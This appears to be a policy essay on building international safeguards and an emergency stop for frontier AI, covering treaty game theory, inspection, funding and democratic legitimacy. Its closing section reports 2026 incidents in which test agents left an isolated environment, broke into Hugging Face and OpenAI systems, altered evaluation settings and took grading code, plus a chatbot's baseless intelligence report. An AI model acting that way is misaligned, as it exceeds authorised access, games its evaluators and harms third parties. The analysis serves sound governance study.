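The problem returns once the treaty is in force. A could claim to be doing its share while secretly leaving the work to B, in which case A would again get 8 and B would get −2. With AI, a state's share would mostly be restraint, such as holding back its own companies, and other states would find a secret laboratory harder to detect than a missed payment.

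Inspections can remove the incentive to cheat if they catch enough cheaters. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater with probability *p*, early enough for the other state to cancel the treaty and leave both with 0. A cheater's expected payoff is then 8 × (1 − *p*), which is less than the honest payoff of 3 once *p* exceeds 5/8, or about 63%. The inspections must also reduce each state's payoff by less than 3, or the treaty is not worth joining. If a secret advance in AI were worth 60 instead of 8, inspectors would have to catch more than 95% of cheaters.

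*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar tests to a pause in frontier AI agreed between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheater could advance faster the longer the pause lasts. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, and less than six if it cheated two years later. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

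Gan's figures describe an invented scenario, so the exact months mean little. The decline matters more because some proposed pauses are long. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. Even when cooperation is possible in Gan's model, a race is still a stable outcome, so governments might not sign a workable treaty.

### Rivalry and inspection

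Wilkinson and colleagues describe AI as a contest in which the United States and China each hope for a strategic advantage the other could not match. President Trump told reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

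Rivalry makes the two-state problem worse, because a state that wants to stay ahead counts its rival's gain as a loss. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons while preparing for war with each other. Gan points out that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them and they have a great deal at stake together, as the two leading AI powers would. Rivals can also agree on penalties. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enforcement can make cheating less worthwhile, whereas verification alone only reveals it.

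Chesterman and Hall think the main divide is instead between governments and companies, since every government is struggling with a technology that private companies control. That may be true of everyday regulation, but a worldwide emergency stop would need both the US and Chinese governments to obey it.

Inspection is a problem for both China and the United States. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies also keep theirs secret. Gan cites an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who checks a data centre for banned training might also learn how to copy the model or sabotage the building. Gan's model includes the financial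 cost of monitoring but not these security risks, so a real agreement would be harder to reach than one in the model.

But attitudes to inspection can change. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but in 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States that banned a class of missiles. Under the treaty, each side kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could check what came out without seeing everything inside, much as an AI inspectorate could count chips without reading a model's weights.

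*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a further objection, that an agreement based on verification would be fragile because either side could abandon it suddenly. But being able to leave suddenly also reduces the incentive to cheat, because a country that detects cheating can abandon the agreement at once, leaving the cheater less chance to build a large lead. That argument depends on quick detection, and Gan's model suggests that detection would have to become quicker the longer a pause lasted.

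### Weak bodies and consensus rules

Wilkinson and colleagues find that most international institutions cannot enforce rules on governments or industry. The UN also lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and spending cuts have made this worse. The United States has withdrawn from the WHO and several other international organisations and agreements. Just Security adds that companies now dominate AI, but international organisations are poorly suited to letting them take part directly and often oppose it.

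This weakness results mostly from the other obstacles, because governments decide how much money and power an international body gets. The IAEA could inspect very little at first and gained broader powers when its members wanted it to have them. If the US and China wanted an AI inspectorate, the UN's budget would not prevent them from creating one. A weak body is still a problem in an emergency, because hiring experts and negotiating access to data centres takes more than a few days.

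Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, would build on existing specialised groups instead of creating one central body. He argues that only networks can respond to the pace of AI. A network would partly avoid the US-China dispute over the UN's role, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes. It could also pass on a warning quickly, but somebody would still need the authority to stop an AI system.

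Consensus rules are another obstacle. UN negotiators often try to get every country to agree, and Wilkinson and colleagues fear that this will weaken any text on AI until nobody objects to it. Critics said the same of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. In the two-state example, each state could sign safely because nothing took effect until the other joined, but applying that rule to 190 countries would give each of them a veto.

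A treaty can avoid this by requiring only the countries it needs. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once 11 countries had joined, provided that they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The coalition of willing countries that Chesterman and Hall propose would also avoid the problem, and it could do research and set shared standards. For an emergency stop, a similar rule might require countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, so the treaty could not take effect without it.

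### Doubts about the danger and fears for growth

Governments cannot easily agree on a failsafe institution when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2026, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at 10%. Earlier that year, the head of the White House's science and technology office objected to building AI policy around "speculative risks" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Wilkinson and colleagues connect such disagreements to falling trust in scientific institutions and to AI companies' control of most of the tests that might settle them.

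A treaty can accommodate some disagreement. Suppose the failsafe costs 10 and is worth 8 to A but only 4 to B, which is less worried. B would refuse to pay half, because it would spend 5 to gain 4. But the failsafe is worth 12 to the two states together, so A could pay 7 and B could pay 3, leaving each 1 ahead. Proposals for AI treaties include similar inducements. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists a joint safety laboratory, a share of AI's benefits and limits on trade with countries that stay out.

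Inducements fail if B thinks the danger is imaginary. The failsafe would then be worth nothing to B, so A would have to pay the full 10 for something worth 8 to A. Only evidence could change B's mind. Chesterman and Hall wrote in July 2026 that the risks were "no longer speculative", citing recently discovered security flaws and AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks. But governments don't have to agree on the odds, just as two homeowners can both want a smoke alarm when one puts the chance of a fire at 1% and the other at 10%.

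Fear of losing growth influences even governments that accept the danger. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the models behind products like ChatGPT because they worried about competitiveness. Kratsios argues more broadly that a focus on safety protects established companies from newcomers and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compares AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world left largely unused for decades.

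That argument is stronger against licensing every model than against a failsafe, which would halt little or nothing in a normal year. Kratsios also says a lack of public trust is one of the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States, so a credible safeguard might help the industry grow. A failsafe would still cost money when it wasn't being used, because inspections take staff time and investors may want a higher return from a data centre that an official could shut down.

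### Why prevention is harder to sell than repair

Chesterman and Hall argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards. They may well be right about the total cost, but politicians also have to consider who pays and when.

Suppose a failsafe would prevent a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. A president who serves four years has a 96% chance of leaving office before the disaster happens, even without the failsafe. The costs are certain and begin with the first budget, and the companies that pay them will complain. If the institution takes ten years to build, two full presidential terms will end before it opens.

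Voters may never notice the benefit of a failsafe institution, because success means that nothing happens. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Year 2000 computer bug. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the bug had never been serious. After a disaster, everyone can see the victims, and a leader who pays for repairs can take the credit within months. Few people will call that spending unnecessary, though it may cost much more than prevention.

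Short terms of office can be at most part of the explanation. Xi Jinping faces no term limit as China's president, yet China has not built an international failsafe. Democracies also spend heavily on armed forces they hope not to use. But armed forces usually have an identifiable enemy, and they win support by providing jobs in many constituencies. An AI failsafe would have few supporters of that kind.

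### The case for waiting

The best argument against building early is that nobody yet knows enough to design the right institution. Just Security cites a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described about half a century ago. While a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive.

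People who want early action tend to stress the second half of the dilemma, but recent events also support the first. Most of the 2023 designs focused on very large training runs. In July 2026 the danger came from agents taking a cybersecurity test, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. An inspectorate founded on those designs in 2023 might have spent its first three years monitoring the wrong things.

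A treaty can also preserve its designers' mistakes. Governments took ten years to correct the Montreal Protocol's switch to HFCs. A mistake in designing an AI institution could be worse, because a power to halt AI systems would be useful to anyone who wanted to control other people. Kratsios warns that centralising control over AI in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

Domestic law may be enough. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that the United States needs little from other countries, because its state and federal institutions could handle most AI issues with enough political support. Even Chesterman thinks existing laws can deal with most uses of AI most of the time. A national regulator can also correct a bad rule without needing other governments to agree.

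Uncertainty about AI is a much stronger argument against fixed technical thresholds than against the rest of a failsafe. Governments do not need to know what next year's models can do before they decide who takes emergency calls at night, who may order a data centre to stop, and what happens if nobody answers. Collingridge advised keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible. An emergency stop makes the release of a model reversible, at least until somebody copies the weights.

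Expiry dates and regular reviews would make technical mistakes easier to correct. They would do less to prevent abuse, because a government that benefits from a power is likely to vote to renew it. Separating the people who order a stop from those who review it would help, but no design removes the risk of abuse.

Domestic law works only while the danger stays within one country. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so an emergency stop in each country and a reliable communication line between the two governments might achieve much of what an international institution would. These measures would also be easier to arrange, and governments could expand them later.

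Nobody can prove that an institution designed now would suit the AI systems of 2030. But if the first serious failure is irreversible, what governments learn by waiting will come too late to use.

### What each side wants

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that competition between the United States and China had stalled talks on global AI governance. The two governments have since made some narrow agreements. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they also planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release.

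In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these agreements lets the US or China inspect or stop the other's AI systems, so Wilkinson and colleagues' judgement that binding, enforceable coordination is close to impossible still stands.

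**The United States** wants to keep its lead and its authority over its own companies. Kratsios told the Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, repeated the administration's scepticism about supranational bodies but said it was discussing joint responses to some security threats with allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

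Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "robust", he was objecting to strong rules from any source, including Congress. A later president might be less hostile to international bodies, but would still govern the country with the most to lose from a halt.

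**China** wants a say in AI rules without giving foreigners access to its laboratories. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026, and in November urged the United States to help keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the November meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Beijing gives up little by making general calls for cooperation while it continues to refuse intrusive inspection.

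China also has reason to distrust a freeze, because it would preserve an American lead. Soviet leaders distrusted the Baruch Plan for the same reason. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

**The European Union** already has strict rules and would benefit if its competitors had them too. It can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people, but it has few frontier companies, makes few chips and cannot switch off a model running in Texas. Wilkinson and colleagues found that the AI Act had failed to win lasting support elsewhere. Fear of an American backlash and of slower growth had pushed Brussels towards softer measures, such as a voluntary code of practice that most major AI companies accepted.

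Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea want access to frontier AI and the investment that comes with it. The British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American money.

Some smaller economies have more leverage than Chesterman's "tragedy" suggests. A Dutch company is the only one that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company manufactures most of those chips. Together, the two governments could slow frontier AI development almost anywhere. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on the United States for their security, so they are unlikely to use this leverage against US wishes.

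**Poorer countries** mostly depend on the United States or China for advanced AI, and they care more about getting access to it than about restricting it. The United States now offers them the technology without the inspections that a bargain like the IAEA's would require. At the Delhi summit, Kratsios announced development loans, a new World Bank fund and a volunteer corps to help developing countries adopt American AI. To persuade these countries to accept inspections, an agency would have to offer them something better.

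## Can anyone but governments pay for it and control it?

Governments have many reasons to hold back from building a failsafe institution for AI, so it is natural to ask whether somebody else could do it. The usual argument that nobody else can has four premises:

1. Only states can compel a company to stop.
2. Only states can make treaties.
3. Nobody else will pay for a safeguard that earns nothing.
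4. Only states have the standing to decide how much risk everyone should run.

Private donors and companies have paid for international safeguards before, and the AI industry has more than enough money to pay for a failsafe institution. But governments hold nearly all the power to compel compliance and make treaties. It is also harder to settle who has the standing to control the institution, because the American and Chinese governments, which have the most power over AI, represent only about a fifth of the world's people.

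### Who can make a company stop

A parliament can ban a dangerous training run, a court can fine a company that breaks the ban, and the police can enter the data centre if the company ignores the court. No private body has these powers over a company that refuses to cooperate. Companies can do a good deal by contract. For example, a cloud provider can cut off a customer within minutes for breaking its terms. But contracts bind only those who sign them, and a developer with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud provider.

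Some private regulators get their power from the state. American law requires brokers who sell shares to the public to join a self-regulating association, which in practice is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. This private non-profit writes rules, charges its members fees and can expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on US financial regulators. Companies would volunteer their models for testing before release, and the tests would become compulsory if the voluntary system worked.

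Carne Ross, a former British diplomat, criticises the plan in *How Power Works* (2026). He expects some companies to stay out, and he points out that financial regulators failed to anticipate the products behind the 2008 crash. Compulsory testing would answer his first objection, but the private body would then need government backing.

A legal power to stop a company is not much use to officials who cannot tell what the company is doing. Wilkinson and colleagues find that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on developers' own reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Regulators also struggle to hire enough technical staff. A court could order a company to halt a dangerous model, but officials might need the company's help to identify the model and confirm that it had stopped.

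### The cryptography request

The US government seems to have faced this problem in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. Both companies told the government.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, then reportedly asked both companies to halt this research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), an account of a New York Times story. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Among other concerns,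 intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a request or announce a pause, and they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

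If the reports are right, one of the world's best-equipped intelligence agencies learned of the danger because two companies chose to report it, and the government then asked for a pause, though it might have tried to order one. Officials can make a request quickly and in private, whereas every hostile government could have learned from a published order where to look for the weaknesses.

Complying with the request may also have been less voluntary than it sounds. VandeHei reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that expects to need the government's approval for its next model has a strong reason to comply.

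However, the episode is a discouraging model for an international stop. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone paused, so a Chinese official would have no reason to believe that anyone had, or to pause Chinese research in return. The request also had no force outside the United States.

### Who can make a treaty

Only states and some organisations they have created, such as the European Union, can be parties to a treaty. An agreement between Anthropic and a Chinese developer would be a contract, and either government could forbid its own company to honour it.

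Private groups can draft a treaty, as MIRI's researchers did with the halt agreement, and can also help carry one out. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions entitle its staff to visit prisoners of war and speak to them without witnesses. An AI treaty could give independent testers a right to enter data centres. Private testers would be quicker to hire than a new corps of international officials, and a government might trust them more than it would trust a rival's civil servants. But governments would have to grant the right of entry, as they did for the Red Cross.

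### What a failsafe would cost

Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Together that is about $740 billion, or $84 million an hour. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720 billion to $740 billion for the same four companies.

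Public bodies have far less. The UK's science department, DSIT, plans to give the country's AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2030, slightly less than the £66 million it received before. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce and implement the AI Act. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and more than a third of it pays for nuclear inspections.

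The table converts these sums at about $1.30 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. It also includes a hypothetical levy of 0.1% on the four companies' capital spending.

| Budget | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | About an hour |
| IAEA, regular budget | Just over €400 million a year | About 6 hours |
| Levy of 0.1% | $740 million a year | About 9 hours |
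| EU AI Act enforcement and implementation | €1 billion in total | About 14 hours |

An inspectorate does not need to match the industry's spending, because it does not have to own what it inspects. The levy would pay for an agency as large as the IAEA, with more than $200 million a year left over. A company that built a $10 billion data centre would pay $10 million.

Companies already finance one international safeguard in roughly this way. Since 1978, businesses that receive large amounts of oil by sea in member countries have paid into international funds that compensate victims of tanker spills. Each business pays according to how many tonnes it receives, and a treaty requires governments to identify these businesses to the funds.

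A levy on capital spending would reach OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through the prices they pay to rent computers, and it would miss Chinese companies unless China joined. It would also charge Amazon for warehouses that have little to do with AI. A levy on advanced chips would target AI better, and governments could collect it from a handful of manufacturers.

Income from either levy would also rise and fall with investment. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, all spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter of 2026. If a stock market crash halved their building plans, the agency would lose half its income, but existing models would be no safer. The agency would need to save part of its income in good years.

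The hardest part is getting anyone to impose the levy. All four companies are American, so Congress could tax their worldwide spending, while other governments could tax only what the companies spend within their borders. An international agency that relied on this levy would depend on the US government, which is the most hostile to global AI rules.

### Private money for public safeguards

Private donors have sometimes paid first and drawn governments in afterwards. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for an international stock of nuclear fuel under the IAEA's control. A country could buy from this stock if a supplier cut it off for political reasons, so it would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs.

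Buffett made his offer through a non-profit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, on the condition that governments contribute another $100 million. The United States gave about half of that, and the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway gave most of the rest. The IAEA's governing board approved the bank in 2010, and the first uranium arrived at its site in Kazakhstan in 2019.

A private donor can start a safeguard that will never earn a profit, as Buffett did. But he could not have stored uranium in Kazakhstan or moved it across Russia and China without those governments' permission, and countries would hardly have relied on one American billionaire for their fuel. Even with the money in place, the project took thirteen years.

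*An IAEA for AI* suggests a similar condition for an AI verification agency. Anthropic would put $1 billion into escrow, to be released once a set number of other contributors joined. The letter acknowledges the danger that a company would be paying its own inspector. It cites longstanding concern about the influence of the Gates Foundation, one of the largest donors to the WHO, and accepts that the problem would be worse if the agency regulated its donor. To address this, it proposes that every company be required to contribute in order to be recognized as a legitimate frontier developer.

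That would reduce one company's influence but not the industry's. A company that refused to pay would lose little except its reputation, unless governments made recognition a condition of selling AI. $1 billion would run an agency the size of the IAEA for about two years. Invested at 4%, it would yield $40 million a year, about half of what Britain spends on its institute.

The vaccine alliance Gavi also began with a large private gift, but it depends on governments. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million in 1999, and Gavi has since helped poorer countries vaccinate more than a billion children. Governments now provide most of its money, and their health services give the injections. In 2025 the US government announced that it would stop contributing, and that June other donors pledged a little over $9 billion towards Gavi's target of $11.9 billion for the next five years.

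Gavi's board includes vaccine makers alongside governments, the WHO and the Gates Foundation. Vaccine makers have useful knowledge. AI companies would too, but if they sat on the board of a failsafe agency, they would be voting on whether to halt their own products.

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, funds itself mostly through small fees on registered names. It still owes its position to the US government. It was founded in 1998 to take over work that the government had funded, and it carried out its main tasks under a US contract until 2016.

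After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russian internet domains such as .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had to stay neutral. Its caution helps keep the internet unified, but a failsafe agency that refused every disputed request would be useless.

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after a new EU regulation prohibited it from serving them. The banks that own SWIFT operated the network, but governments decided when to cut off access to it. An AI failsafe could divide the work in the same way.

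AI companies already pay for some safety research that earns them nothing directly. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that OpenAI gave £5.6 million to a UK AI Security Institute fund, which had more than £27 million for about 60 projects. The donors get useful research and some goodwill in return. They seem less likely to pay voluntarily for an agency that could shut them down.

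*Independent AGI Safety Companies* proposes the opposite split, in which governments pay and independent companies do the work. These companies would build monitors and automatic shutdown systems, and could block unsafe releases. They would never develop advanced AI themselves, and their charters would protect them from day-to-day politics, as central banks' charters do. This arrangement would remove the conflict of interest inside AI developers, but the power to block a release would still come from the state, and a displeased government could cut the companies' budget.

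### The danger of state control

Governments have misused the power to shut down technology before, most obviously with the internet. During mass protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for about five days. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Governments imposed many of them during protests or conflicts, and some during school exams to prevent cheating. A government with an emergency stop for AI might likewise use a false emergency shortly before an election to stop its opponents from organising with AI.

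Governments could also use an international stop to hold back rival countries. A government whose companies are behind has a motive to call the leading model dangerous, while the leader's government has a motive to call it safe. One remedy would be to make every stop apply to comparable systems in the country that asks for it. A false alarm would then hurt that government's own industry, but so would a justified one, and a government might stay silent about a danger to protect its companies.

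Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. If the US administration has quietly rejected several models, as VandeHei reports, outsiders cannot check whether it did so for safety or to favour one company. Publishing the reasons for every stop, after a delay if necessary, would help them check.

Governments also buy AI, and as customers they may want the opposite of what a safety agency wants. Anthropic asked the US Defense Department for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might endanger national security. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

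The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

An army would understandably want software that its supplier cannot switch off during a battle. But an emergency stop works only if somebody can switch the system off. If governments treat that ability as a threat, companies that sell to them will have a reason to remove it, and military systems may end up not covered by any failsafe.

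Governments also promote AI. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), the former US diplomat Karen Kornbluh complains that the American testing centre, despite two changes of name, still sits inside the Commerce Department, whose job includes helping American business. The United States once had the same arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

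Ross trusts neither governments nor companies with control. He argues in *How Power Works* that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because only governments had them, whereas anyone can download and alter many AI models. He thinks central control might even spread harm, and would rather make society resistant to AI's dangers by distributing power widely, an idea he calls "just a hypothesis". His argument is convincing for models that developers have already published, but weaker for frontier training, which still takes huge data centres that few companies own. A more resistant society would also take many years to create.

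### A world citizens' assembly

A government can have the legal authority to decide and still disagree with most of its people. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) cites a poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place, and complains that a few executives and officials decide such matters without political accountability.

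Polls record quick answers to questions that people may never have considered, and the results vary with the wording. Elected governments have a better claim to decide than a polling company does, but that claim is weaker outside their own countries. If an American model went wrong in forty countries, most of the people affected would have had no vote in electing the government that allowed it.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants to give them a say. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), she proposes a global process with three stages:

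- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
- People from different countries would then discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

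A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who hear from experts and deliberate before they decide. In theory, a large enough random group will reflect the public's range of knowledge and opinion without the hostility of party politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls such groups "lossy representations" of the public, borrowing a computer science term for compressed copies that lose some of the original's detail.

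Landemore's proposal has some practical precedents. Ireland and France have held national citizens' assemblies, and in 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss online bullying. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, though its initial focus was climate change.

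*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which Landemore wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, explains how an assembly might slow a race. They compare the race to a stag hunt, in which several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, but then the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and takes the hare only for fear that another will leave.

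Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 5 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other country does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a country thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will slow down, slowing down is worth 2.5 on average, so it races. At 70%, slowing down is worth 3.5, so it slows down. The tipping point is 60%. A trusted witness could therefore end the race just by raising each side's confidence in the other above that level.

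This would not work if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the free-riding problem between states described earlier, because a country would do better by cheating even if it were certain its rival would hold back. The disagreement is over whether a lead in AI is worth more than shared safety. Landemore and Tang think safety is worth more, since a rushed system might ruin the winner too. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that he values the lead more.

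Even in a stag hunt, where each government would cooperate if it were confident that the others would, governments need evidence from a source they trust. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot reassure a rival government if the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply. An assembly would be more independent, but its members could not inspect a data centre themselves. They would rely on the same inspectors and meters as everyone else, so governments that distrusted the inspectors would have little reason to trust the assembly.

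DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* objects to company-run consultations because AI companies choose the questions and are free to ignore the answers. Landemore acknowledges that the chatbots are not neutral either. The Economist found that leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it used for comparison. Landemore wants the slower human stages partly to correct for this.

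Powerful governments might also reject an assembly that represented the world fairly. If organisers drew 1,000 people at random from the whole world, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to let such a group halt an American company, and the Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their own government. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She concedes that only public authorities can give the assemblies official standing, public funding and a promise to act on the results.

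An assembly would also be too slow to manage an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that ordinary citizens are poorly equipped to diagnose a technical failure, and that briefing them on the details could spread dangerous information. They are better suited to setting limits in advance and reviewing decisions afterwards. In the Saturday-night case, an assembly might have decided years earlier that officials could freeze a bank's servers without warning but needed stronger evidence to restrict a hospital's model. It could later judge whether officials had kept to those limits.

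## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had authorised them to enter, causing no known deaths. The incidents therefore tested whether a warning shot would lead governments to build safety institutions. Governments responded within months. The UN Security Council met, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, and California sued OpenAI. But by early December, none of these steps had given an international body the power to stop an AI system.

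### The incidents

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills in environments that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

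The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

In September it emerged that AI agents had also gained access to US and Australian government systems. Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

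Another reported incident involved a chatbot's error rather than a rogue agent, and it could have led to a confrontation between the United States and China. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report of 18 September. That spring, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. The military called off the operation after a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis.

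CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were not aware of the matter. If the account is accurate, a chatbot's mistake would have led American troops to board a Chinese ship had one careful reader not intervened.

### Were these serious incidents?

The answer depends on the definition. The table applies the main ones to three of the events.

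| Definition | Hugging Face break-in | Australian database | Cargo ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes or nearly causes grave harm | Arguable | Doubtful | Yes |
| OECD "serious incident" | Doubtful | Only if it seriously breached people's rights | No, a hazard |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Possibly, if it exposed Europeans' personal data | Unlikely | No, the Act excludes military AI |
| Harm on the scale of a major natural disaster | No | No | No |
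| Three-level scale in *Signals in the Noise* | Deviation | Deviation | Not on the scale, because people kept control |

The Hugging Face break-in did actual harm, so it was at least an incident by the OECD's definition. It killed nobody and did not shut down a power grid or a hospital, so anyone calling it serious would have to argue that it seriously harmed property or seriously breached laws protecting people's rights. The EU's lower bar for rights violations would be easier to meet, since those rights cover personal data.

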